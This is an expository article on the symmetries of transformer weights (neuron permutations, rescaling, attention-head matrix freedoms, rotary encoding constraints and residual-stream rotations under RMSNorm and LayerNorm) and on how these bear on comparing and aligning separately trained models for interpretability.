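# Aligning the weights of separately trained transformers: permutation, rotation and sign ambiguity, and what remains after it is removed

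## Why two networks with the same behaviour can have unrelated weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network does some task well. If the same design is trained twice from different random weights, the two networks usually perform about equally well, but their weights, compared one by one, have almost nothing in common. This holds for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models.

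Two networks with the same behaviour can have different weights partly because many changes to a network's weights leave its output the same for every input. Such a change is called a symmetry, and the full set of them for a given design is its symmetry group. Aligning two networks means searching that group for the change that brings one network's weights closest to the other's. The difference that remains after the best alignment found is called the residual divergence. It may mean that training produced two different internal mechanisms, that the search missed a better match, or that the weights differ in ways that don't affect the mechanism.

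### Two neurons, swapped and rescaled

The smallest useful case has one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies $x$ by an incoming weight and applies the ReLU function, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output adds up the neurons' values, each times an outgoing weight. Let network A be

$$f_A(x) = 1\cdot\text{ReLU}(2x) + 3\cdot\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

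One neuron responds only to positive inputs, the other only to negative ones. To make network B, swap the two neurons, then double the incoming weight of the neuron for positive inputs and halve its outgoing weight:

$$f_B(x) = 3\cdot\text{ReLU}(-x) + 0.5\cdot\text{ReLU}(4x).$$

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output at $x=1$ | Output at $x=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1 | 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
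| B | −1, 4 | 3, 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5, 1.5 | 2, 1.75 | 3.625 | 0 |

A and B agree on every input, not just these two. The Euclidean distance between their lists of four weights is $\sqrt{44.25} \approx 6.65$, while A's list is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$ from the list of all zeros. A is therefore closer to a network that outputs zero on every input than it is to B.

Averaging the weights of the two networks gives a network that computes a different function. Both of its neurons have positive incoming weights, so neither responds to negative inputs, and its output for positive inputs is nearly twice the correct size. Most of the error comes from the swap. Averaging A with a copy that differs only by the swap gives the right answer for positive inputs but zero for all negative ones. Averaging A with a copy that differs only by the rescaling gives 2.25 instead of 2 at $x=1$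 and the right answer at $x=-1$.

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes two ways to change the weights of a fully connected ReLU network of any depth without changing its function. The first is to permute the neurons of a hidden layer, moving their weights and biases with them. The second is to multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by any $c > 0$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, which works because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, the weights of two networks with the same function can be arbitrarily far apart. The number of permutations is finite, but a layer of 256 neurons already has about $10^{507}$.

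### What a seed changes

In practice the random start comes from a seed, a number that fixes a training run's random choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examines the seed's effect on the Pythia models, a public family of language models made for research. The seed set both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. The study added nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of fifty including the original runs. On the tests where the models beat guessing, only two of the fifty had clearly unusual accuracy for their size, and both had sudden spikes in loss (the error that training reduces).

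Models trained from different seeds reached similar accuracy but gave different answers to some questions. van der Wal and colleagues also compared individual multiple-choice answers across seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. Separately trained language models therefore have only roughly the same behaviour. A symmetry preserves every output exactly, so no symmetry can relate two networks that answer some questions differently, and aligning them by symmetry will always leave some difference.

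### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's vector is the starting value of its residual stream, a running vector to which every later layer adds its output. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

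Between the two come layers of two kinds. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several heads working in parallel, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that two matrix products determine what a head does. If $x_i$ is the stream at token $i$, the head scores each token $j$ by

$$x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j,$$

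and turns the scores into proportions. It then adds $(W_O W_V)\,x_j$ to the stream at token $i$, for each $j$, in those proportions. The QK product $W_Q^\top W_K$ therefore fixes where the head attends, and the OV product $W_O W_V$ fixes what it writes there. The four separate matrices matter only through these products.

Feed-forward layers act on each token separately. Each is a larger version of the two-neuron network, with a matrix, a nonlinear function such as ReLU on each neuron, and a second matrix back to the stream. Before each layer, normalisation brings the stream vector to a standard scale and multiplies each coordinate by a trained factor, called its gain. A weight matrix comes next, so one can multiply the gains into that matrix without changing the result, which is called gain folding.

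The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, the values that neurons, heads and the residual stream take, change with every input. An alignment can use either. Weights describe the network for all inputs, while activations show only what happens on the inputs that someone chose to run. However, two networks can process the same text, which makes their activations comparable.

Permuting the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers also leaves its behaviour unchanged. The residual stream allows a much larger set of transformations. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating every matrix that interacts with the stream preserves the model's behaviour. For example, suppose one layer writes the vector (3, 1) and a later neuron has incoming weights (2, 5), so it receives 3·2 + 1·5 = 11. Rotating both by ninety degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−5, 2), and the neuron still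 receives 5 + 6 = 11. In general, if $R$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, "rotation" for short), every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream becomes $RW$, every matrix $V$ that reads from it becomes $VR^\top$, and the two changes cancel because $R^\top R = I$. Per-coordinate gains would prevent this cancellation, which is why they are folded into the weights first. A transformer's exact symmetries depend on its normalisation and other design details.

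A sign flip, which multiplies one coordinate of the stream by −1 wherever it occurs, is the simplest such reflection. Combining sign flips with a reordering of coordinates gives a signed permutation. Neither rotations nor sign flips work on ReLU neurons, since $\text{ReLU}(-z)$ is not $-\text{ReLU}(z)$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains this difference using the idea of a privileged basis. Neurons have one because a function acts on each of them separately, which makes their individual axes meaningful, while nothing in the stream singles out one axis over another.

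### Finding a permutation or a rotation

Linear assignment is the problem of pairing the items in two lists one to one so that the total score is the best possible. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly without trying every pairing. To match the neurons of A with those of B, one can score each pair by multiplying their incoming weights together, multiplying their outgoing weights together, and adding the two products. Pairing the neurons in the order listed gives a total of −1.5, while pairing them crosswise gives 18.5, so the algorithm finds the swap.

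The counterpart for rotations is the Procrustes fit. Given matrices $X$ and $Y$ whose rows hold two networks' activations on the same inputs, it finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises $\lVert XR - Y \rVert$. The singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into two rotations and a set of stretches, gives $R$ directly. If $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $R = UV^\top$.

Each method solves a single matching problem exactly. Aligning two transformers involves many of these problems at once, and the best choice in one layer depends on the choices in the others, so alignment requires a search.

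### Features and ablation

Matching the weights of two networks does not by itself explain what either one does. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, and single neurons are often poor units for these explanations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other structures in activation space that each correspond to one concept and influence what the network does. A circuit is a set of features or components together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour.

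A sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding features. It consists of an encoder, which rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a much longer list $z$ with few non-zero entries, and a decoder $D$, which rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Its training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the second term penalises the total size of the entries and so pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature. The tool has a seed problem of its own, though. With the data and the design of the autoencoder held fixed, often fewer than half of the features recur when only the autoencoder's seed changes, according to Barez and colleagues, and the rare features vary most. Two feature lists that disagree are thus weak evidence that two networks do.

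Ablation tests what a component contributes by replacing its activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measuring how the output changes. Setting the first neuron of network A to zero removes the response to positive inputs and leaves the rest intact. Zeroing the second neuron of B has exactly the same effect, so ablation results carry over between the networks once one knows which neurons correspond.

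### The universality hypothesis

An explanation of one trained network may hold for that network alone. The hope that it holds more widely is called universality, and its best-known statement comes from Olah and colleagues: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim speculative and their own evidence anecdotal. It was mainly that several image networks contained low-level detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. They also warned against relying on correlation, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same pictures even though they are different features.

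Much of how researchers plan their work depends on the answer. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest sense, one could imagine researchers filling in a "periodic table of visual features" across models. If it mostly failed, they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) raised the same worry about language models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They wrote that researchers assign roles to particular attention heads but rarely check whether a retrained copy has similar heads. In their medical example, a doctor can learn little about a disease from a circuit in a model trained on data about it if the circuit disappears when the model is retrained with a new seed.

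Barez and colleagues distinguish weak and strong forms of the universality hypothesis. In the weak form, networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but may encode them differently, while in the strong form the encodings converge too. They find more support for the weak form and note that the similarity measures used to support the strong form have proved fragile. Even the weak form has exceptions when design and training data also vary. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* traced how models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers, and found a consistent circuit of localised attention heads within the Qwen family. In other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. The comparison does not show what effect changing only the random seed would have.

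### Three questions that often run together

A claim that two networks are "the same" can answer any of three questions.

1. Do they compute the same function, giving the same output for every input?
2. Do they have the same weights up to symmetry, so that some element of the symmetry group turns one set into the other?
3. Do they use the same mechanism, so that corresponding parts do corresponding jobs and an explanation of one network predicts what an ablation will do in the other?

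Equal weights up to symmetry settle everything. The functions match by definition, and the symmetry itself says which part of one network corresponds to which part of the other. Nothing so convenient follows from equal functions. Consider two networks with three neurons each:

$$f_C(x) = 1\cdot\text{ReLU}(x) + 1\cdot\text{ReLU}(x) + 3\cdot\text{ReLU}(-x),$$
$$f_D(x) = 1.5\cdot\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\cdot\text{ReLU}(x) + 3\cdot\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

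C and D both compute the same function as A. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls this relation functional equivalence, and it can hold within one architecture or between architectures of different sizes. But no permutation or rescaling turns C into D. Rescaling a neuron does not change the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, and these products are 1, 1 and −3 in C but 1.5, 0.5 and −3 in D.

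Ablation also distinguishes C from D. Removing the first neuron eliminates half of C's response to positive inputs and three quarters of D's. Whether the two networks count as having different mechanisms depends on how detailed a description one wants. In both, one group of neurons responds to positive inputs and one neuron responds to negative inputs. They differ only in how the response to positive inputs is divided within the group.

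The weights of C and D can change without changing the function because a neuron is duplicated, but deeper networks can have this freedom without duplicates. Grigsby and colleagues use the term "hidden symmetry" for a change to the weights that preserves the function only at particular weight settings. For instance, if a neuron in a later layer never becomes active, its outgoing weights can take any value. They proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive measure has no hidden symmetries. Their experiments with random weights suggest that settings without hidden symmetries become rarer as networks get deeper and more common as the layers and the input widen together. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) constructed networks in which the function of each pair of consecutive layers determines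 its weights up to permutation and rescaling, but the function of the whole network does not. These results concern fully connected ReLU networks. They show that two networks may compute the same function even if a perfectly executed alignment fails to match their weights.

A large difference in weights does not prove that two networks use different mechanisms. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked the smallest Pythia model across seeds as it learned to use context to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. The ability developed similarly in every run, but the key attention heads were in different layers. The paper suggests that different mechanisms may produce the same capability. That is possible, but the same result would appear if a head did the same job one layer later. Permutations reorder heads only within a layer, so a weight comparison would show a large difference in either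 case.

A network's behaviour can have more than one mechanistic explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a single network's behaviour, and that several algorithms passed the field's usual causal tests. Two researchers could therefore explain identical networks differently, so anyone comparing mechanisms has to state their criterion in advance. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) does this with separate numerical tests for outputs, weights after alignment, and the effects of intervening on components, so a pair of networks can pass one test and fail another.

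## Proofs of which weight changes leave a transformer's function unchanged

Most of a transformer's known symmetries have one-line proofs. The proof multiplies one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse, so the two changes cancel. The choice of invertible matrix depends on what the network does between the two weight matrices. If it does nothing, any invertible matrix works. If it normalises a vector's length, the matrix has to be a rotation, and if it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, usually only a reordering of the coordinates works. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, rank a transformer's components by which of these changes they allow. Proving that a list of symmetries is complete is much harder, and researchers have done it only for parts of the architecture.

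### Neurons in the feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer computes

$$F(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The neurons change places under

$$W_1 \to PW_1,\qquad b_1 \to Pb_1,\qquad W_2 \to W_2P^\top.$$

Since $\phi$ treats all neurons alike, $\phi(Pz) = P\phi(z)$, and the output is unchanged because $W_2P^\top P\phi(z) = W_2\phi(z)$.

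Some choices of $\phi$ allow other changes besides reordering. With ReLU, neurons can also be rescaled by replacing $P$ with a diagonal matrix $C$ of positive numbers and $P^\top$ with $C^{-1}$. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) class reordering as a discrete symmetry and rescaling as a continuous one. Rescaling can change the weights gradually while keeping the function the same throughout, whereas reordering jumps from one equivalent setting to another.

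With tanh, the entries of $C$ can be 1 or −1, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) credits Hecht-Nielsen (1990) with describing the reorderings. Sussmann (1992) proved that reorderings and sign flips are the only symmetries of a tanh network with one hidden layer, if no smaller network of the same kind computes the same function.

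Language models now more often use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It has neither extra symmetry, since $\text{GELU}(2z)$ is not $2\,\text{GELU}(z)$ and $\text{GELU}(-z)$ is not $-\text{GELU}(z)$, so Theus and colleagues allow only reordering. Many models also have gated layers, which compute

$$W_{\text{down}}\big[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, explain why the weights cannot absorb a rotation of these neurons. A rotation mixes coordinates that $\sigma$ handles separately, and rotating two vectors before multiplying them entry by entry does not give the rotated product. Rescaling does work here, though. One can multiply a row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by any non-zero number $c$ and divide the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by $c$, because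 no nonlinear function acts on $W_{\text{up}}x$ alone. As $c$ can be negative, gated neurons have sign flips too.

### Inside and between attention heads

An attention head scores pairs of tokens with the QK product $W_Q^\top W_K$ and writes with the OV product $W_OW_V$. Nothing nonlinear stands between the two matrices of either product. The softmax function, which turns scores into proportions, acts only after the head has multiplied queries and keys together, and averaging the values in those proportions is a linear step. For a head of size $d_h$, any two invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrices $S$ and $T$ therefore give a symmetry:

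$$W_Q \to SW_Q,\quad W_K \to S^{-\top}W_K,\qquad W_V \to TW_V,\quad W_O \to W_OT^{-1}.$$

Replacing $W_Q$ with $SW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $S^{-\top}W_K$ leaves their product unchanged, since $(SW_Q)^\top S^{-\top}W_K = W_Q^\top S^\top S^{-\top}W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$. Similarly, replacing $W_V$ with $TW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OT^{-1}$ gives $W_OT^{-1}TW_V = W_OW_V$. In a head of size one, $S$ is a single number, and setting $S = 2$ doubles every query and halves every key.

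Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts $d_h^2$ free dimensions for each product. If the heads divide the width of the stream equally, these dimensions add up to $1/(2H)$ of the number of attention weights in a layer with $H$ heads, so using more heads reduces the redundancy.

Some models add a bias, a constant vector, to each query, key and value. The query and key biases change along with their matrices, to $Sb_Q$ and $S^{-\top}b_K$. Morrow shows that the key and value biases are redundant. The key bias adds the same amount to all of a given query's scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The value bias adds a constant to the head's output, because the proportions sum to one, so the output projection's bias can absorb it.

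The random initial weights affect which of the equivalent weight settings a run reaches. Morrow proved that $W_QW_Q^\top - W_KW_K^\top$ keeps its initial value under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. In small training runs on Shakespeare's text, plain gradient descent kept the size of this difference constant, but AdamW, a more elaborate and widely used method, did not. Morrow also reset the AdamW weights every 200 steps to an equivalent setting where the difference is zero, and the overall loss did not change. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, can differ between equivalent settings. Bento and Seabra point out that the penalty stays the same when $S$ or $T$ is a rotation, but not for invertible matrices in general.

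Reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged, because the layer adds their outputs, but all four matrices of a head must move together. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts the orderings this allows in a layer with two heads of width four. The layer's eight coordinates have 40,320 orderings, of which only 1,152 keep each head's coordinates together. The other 39,168 mix coordinates between heads, which changes the function. If query-key coordinates and value coordinates can reorder independently within each head, the number of valid combinations rises to $24^4 \times 2 = 663{,}552$.

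### Rotary encoding and grouped queries

Many models encode the order of tokens with rotary position encoding. It divides a head's coordinates into pairs, each spanning a plane, and rotates the query and key vectors in each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every plane has its own speed of rotation, called its frequency. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens:

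$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top\,\Theta_{j-i}\,W_K\,x_j,$$

where $\Theta_t$ is the combined rotation for distance $t$. This matrix now stands between $W_Q$ and $W_K$. For the change by $S$ to cancel, $S^\top\Theta_tS^{-\top}$ has to equal $\Theta_t$ at every distance, which means that $S^\top$ must commute with every $\Theta_t$.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) works out which matrices commute. If all the frequencies differ, $S$ cannot mix planes, because they turn at different speeds. Within one plane, the only matrices that commute with a rotation have the form

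$$\begin{pmatrix} a & -b\\ b & a\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a rotation combined with a scaling. Queries and keys turn by the same angle, and the queries grow by the factor by which the keys shrink. Each plane contributes two free numbers, so the query-key freedom falls from $d_h^2$ dimensions to $d_h$, or from 4,096 to 64 in a head of size 64. If $m$ planes share a frequency, they can mix with one another, and the allowed block becomes any invertible $m \times m$ matrix of complex numbers. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, arrives at the same rotation and positive scaling in each plane.

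Even some reorderings change the function under rotary encoding. Swapping the two coordinates of a plane in both queries and keys reverses the direction of rotation, turning $\Theta_t$ into $\Theta_{-t}$. That plane then contributes to the score of a token three places back as though the token were three places ahead. Rotary encoding also gives the key bias an effect, because the bias rotates with the key's position and no longer adds the same amount to every score.

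Rotary encoding acts only on queries and keys, so it does not reduce the value-output freedom. Sinusoidal encoding, an older method, adds a fixed vector for each position to the input. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) showed in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that sinusoidal encoding leaves the symmetry group of attention unchanged, since it only shifts the input.

Grouped-query attention also restricts which weight changes preserve the function, because several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that, for rescaling, all the query heads in a group need the same factor, because the shared key can undo only one. The same applies to $S$ and $T$, so each group has one of each. Morrow's example is Llama-2-70B, which uses both grouping and rotary encoding and has 64 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups. Without either feature, the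 query-key freedom in each layer would have 1,048,576 dimensions. Grouping reduces this to 131,072, and rotary encoding reduces it further to 1,024.

Grouping also restricts how heads can be reordered. Query heads can be swapped within a group, and whole groups can be swapped, but a query head moved alone to another group would use the wrong keys. With 64 query heads in 8 groups of 8, about $3 \times 10^{41}$ of the roughly $10^{89}$ orderings leave the function unchanged.

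### When attention has no other symmetries

The checks so far prove that certain changes are safe. A converse theorem has to show that if two sets of weights compute the same function, one of these changes connects them. Tran and colleagues restate such a theorem, from 2025, for a single attention layer without rotary encoding. Suppose that two layers give the same output for every input sequence, and that both meet two conditions:

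1. All of the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ have full rank $d_h$, so that no head has unused dimensions.
2. Within each layer, no two heads have the same QK product.

The two layers then have the same number of heads, and you can turn one layer into the other by reordering its heads and applying a separate $S$ and $T$ to each head.

Both conditions rule out real exceptions. If $W_V$ is zero, the head writes nothing, so its QK product can take any value. If two heads have the same QK product, only the sum of their OV products matters, so part of one head's OV product can be moved to the other. Theus and colleagues describe how to split a head into two with the same QK product, giving one a share $\alpha$ of the OV product and the other $1-\alpha$. Networks C and D in the previous section differ by the same kind of split, applied to a neuron. The conditions hold for all weight settings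 outside a set of measure zero, although a trained head could come close to violating them.

Tran and colleagues' new theorem covers rotary encoding. It keeps the rank condition but replaces the second condition with one on the family of matrices $W_Q^\top\Theta_tW_K$ for all distances $t$. None of these matrices may be zero, and no two heads in a layer may have the same family. At distance zero, only the symmetric part of the matrix $A$ counts, because a token's score with itself, $x^\top Ax$, depends only on that part. Under these conditions, the only symmetries are reorderings of heads, a rotation and scaling in each query-key plane, and an invertible matrix inside each value-output pair.

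The proof first shows that heads are independent, meaning that if heads with different scoring families add up to zero for every input, each of their OV products must be zero. Tran and colleagues multiply out the softmax denominators, which leaves a sum of exponentials with polynomial exponents. Such a sum can be zero everywhere only if its terms cancel. Subtracting one layer from another with the same function gives a larger layer that always outputs zero. Full rank rules out zero OV products, so each head of one layer must share its scoring family with a head of the other, and their OV products must be equal. The last step is to show that if two pairs of full-rank matrices have the same product, the pairs differ only by an allowed $S$ or $T$.

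*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives a corresponding result for grouped-query attention. If the matrices have full rank and the attention matrices are distinct, the only freedom inside the heads is the choice of one invertible query-key matrix and one invertible value-output matrix per group.

These theorems treat one layer, whose input can be any sequence of vectors, but later layers in a deep network receive only what earlier layers output. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* listed as an open problem what the function of a deep nonlinear attention network determines about its weights. In October, Konda (2026) solved it in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* for a simplified design, a stack of single-head softmax layers with no residual stream, masking, normalisation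 or feed-forward layers.

Without a residual stream, the coordinates between two layers can change by any invertible matrix, so Konda expresses everything in the coordinates of the input. Let $A_i$ be the QK product of layer $i$, and let $L_i = V_i\cdots V_1$ be the product of the value maps up to that layer, with $L_0 = I$. In a stack of $N$ layers, the quantities to recover are the combined value map $L_N$ and the score matrices

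$$M_i = L_{i-1}^\top A_iL_{i-1}.$$

The function determines all of them exactly if $L_N$ is not zero and every $M_i$ has a non-zero symmetric part. For softmax, the last score matrix does not have to satisfy the second condition.

Konda's proof recovers the layers one at a time. If all input tokens are the same vector $m$, averaging them changes nothing, and the output $L_Nm$ reveals the value map. The proof then uses two tokens, $m + \varepsilon z$ and $m - \varepsilon z$, with $\varepsilon$ small. Ignoring the value maps, the first layer shifts their mean by about $\varepsilon^2 z\,(m^\top Mz)$ and shrinks each token's offset from the mean to about $\varepsilon^3 z\,(z^\top Mz)$. Because the tokens are now much closer together, the second layer shifts the mean only at order $\varepsilon^6$, and the third at order $\varepsilon^{18}$. Each layer's effect first appears at a different order,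 so one can find the first score matrix, subtract everything the first layer contributes, and go on to the second.

The result has exceptions. If a layer's score matrix is zero, every token receives the same unweighted average, so the tokens become identical and the score matrices of later layers can take any value without changing the function. Similarly, a neuron that never becomes active can have any outgoing weights. With only two tokens, a score matrix with $M^\top = -M$ has the same effect as a zero matrix. The result is also fragile in practice. Detecting the last score matrix from derivatives of the function at the zero input requires derivatives of order 3 in a one-layer network, but order 55 in a four-layer one. Two networks could therefore differ in a late layer, and in principle in their function, without any realistic measurement detecting it.

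None of these theorems covers a complete transformer. Tran and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model, and Konda's result leaves out most of the components. A full transformer may therefore have symmetries beyond the known ones.

### Rotations of the residual stream

The remaining symmetry, the rotation of the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix $R$, acts on all layers at once. Whether it works depends on the normalisation before each layer. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which computes

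$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \Gamma\,\frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k h_k^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $d$ is the width of the stream, $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of gains $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_d$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A rotation does not change $\sum_k h_k^2$. With all gains equal to one, then, $\text{RMSNorm}(Rh) = R\,\text{RMSNorm}(h)$, and the next matrix cancels $R$.

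The same rotation must apply throughout the model, because each layer adds its output to the stream and both must use the same coordinates. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) contrasts this with the matrices inside the heads, which can be chosen independently in each layer. Rescaling the whole stream would also be a symmetry if $\epsilon$ were zero, but in real models it is only approximate. *Same Function, Different Gradients* leaves such near-symmetries out of its main tests for that reason.

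The stream rotations that an RMSNorm model permits depend on how the gains are treated. Theus and colleagues fold the diagonal gain matrix $\Gamma$ into the next matrix, replacing $W$ with $W\Gamma$ and leaving all gains equal to one, which allows any rotation. Sweeney keeps $\Gamma$ separate and requires the normalised vector to rotate by $R$ along with the stream. Under these conditions, Sweeney proves that only signed permutations are possible.

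This requirement leads to signed permutations in a few steps. Let $\Gamma'$ be the new gain matrix, with entries $\gamma'_i$. Rotating the stream and then applying $\Gamma'$ must give the same vector as applying $\Gamma$ and then rotating, so

$$\Gamma'R = R\,\Gamma, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \Gamma' = R\,\Gamma R^\top.$$

The matrix $R\,\Gamma R^\top$ therefore has to be diagonal. Comparing the entries in row $i$ and column $j$ gives

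$$R_{ij}\,(\gamma'_i - \gamma_j) = 0.$$

If the gains are all distinct, $\gamma'_i$ can equal at most one of them, so row $i$ of $R$ has at most one non-zero entry. Since $R$ is orthogonal, each row has length one, so that entry is 1 or −1, and the non-zero entries of different rows are in different columns. $R$ is therefore a signed permutation. Conversely, every signed permutation works. The gains are permuted along with their coordinates and keep their signs, because each sign in $R$ appears twice in $R\,\Gamma R^\top$ and cancels.

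The same $R$ has to satisfy the equation for every normalisation layer in the model, so two coordinates can mix only if their gains are equal in all of these layers. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models from the Llama, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Single layers had ties involving up to 345 coordinates, but no two coordinates had equal gains in every layer of any model.

The restriction concerns the form of the weight change more than the function. Any rotation is still possible with non-zero gains left in place if the next matrix changes from $W$ to $W\Gamma R^\top\Gamma^{-1}$ instead of $WR^\top$. The gains then cancel in the product, just as if they had been folded in before the rotation and taken out afterward. Some models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so both must change in the same way. If the final gains are distinct and the shared matrix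 has full rank, only signed permutations preserve the sharing. Sweeney's narrower group also matters for following single coordinates from one model to another, because a general rotation mixes each coordinate with all the others.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean from each coordinate before dividing by the standard deviation. This removes the component of the stream along the all-ones vector. For the rotated network to remove the same component, $R$ has to send the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. A signed permutation sends the all-ones vector to a vector of the permutation's signs, so the signs must all be equal, and $R$ must be a permutation or a permutation combined with a sign flip of the whole stream.

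Once a LayerNorm model's gains are folded into the weight matrices that follow, any rotation of the residual stream that preserves the all-ones direction leaves the model's function unchanged. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* describes this group of rotations. Theus and colleagues also move the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm and permits all rotations.

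| Normalisation | Gains | Allowed changes of the stream | Size at width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Folded into the next matrix | Any rotation or reflection | 130,816 dimensions |
| RMSNorm | Separate and distinct | Signed permutations | $2^{512} \times 512!$ changes |
| LayerNorm | Folded into the next matrix | Rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones direction | 130,305 dimensions |
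| LayerNorm | Separate and distinct | Permutations and one global sign flip | $2 \times 512!$ changes |

Sweeney tested the two discrete groups on seven models. Random allowed changes moved no output score by more than 0.00013, which is within rounding error. But flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved scores by as much as 105.8.

### The freedom in one small model

An example transformer has 6 layers and a residual stream of width 512. Each layer has 8 attention heads of size 64 and 2,048 GELU feed-forward neurons. The model uses RMSNorm, with the gains folded into the weight matrices that follow, and has no rotary position encoding.

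| Source of freedom | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the stream | $512 \times 511 / 2$ | 130,816 dimensions |
| Matrices inside heads | $6 \times 8 \times 2 \times 64^2$ | 393,216 dimensions |
| Order of heads, per layer | $8!$ | 40,320 orderings |
| Order of neurons, per layer | $2{,}048!$ | about $10^{5894}$ orderings |

The first formula holds because an orthogonal matrix of width $d$ has $d(d-1)/2$ free dimensions, one for each pair of axes. The second counts two invertible matrices for every head. The continuous freedom totals 524,032 dimensions, about 2.8% of the 18.9 million weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices. Two equivalent networks can still look unrelated, because a single rotation of the residual stream can change nearly every entry of every matrix.

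Rotary encoding would reduce the freedom inside the attention heads from 393,216 dimensions to 199,680, and almost all of what remains would be in the value-output pairs. ReLU neurons would add 12,288 dimensions to the total, one for the scale of each neuron.

### Why the function alone cannot fix a correspondence

Suppose that someone wants a rule for matching the parts of two networks from their outputs alone. Sweeney proved that no such rule can exist. Let $A(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be the symmetry that the rule returns for carrying the weights $\theta_2$ into the coordinates of $\theta_1$, and let $H$ be any symmetry. The weights $H\theta_2$ compute the same function as $\theta_2$, so a rule that depends only on functions must give

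$$A(\theta_1, H\theta_2) = A(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

But a useful rule also has to undo $H$, so that both versions of the second network end up in the same place:

$$A(\theta_1, H\theta_2) = A(\theta_1, \theta_2)\,H^{-1}.$$

Together, the two equations force $H$ to be the identity, so they contradict each other if the architecture has any other symmetry.

In the two-neuron networks A and B from the previous section, A's first neuron corresponds to B's second. Swapping B's neurons leaves its function unchanged, so a rule based only on the function would still pair A's first neuron with B's second, even though the correct partner is now B's first.

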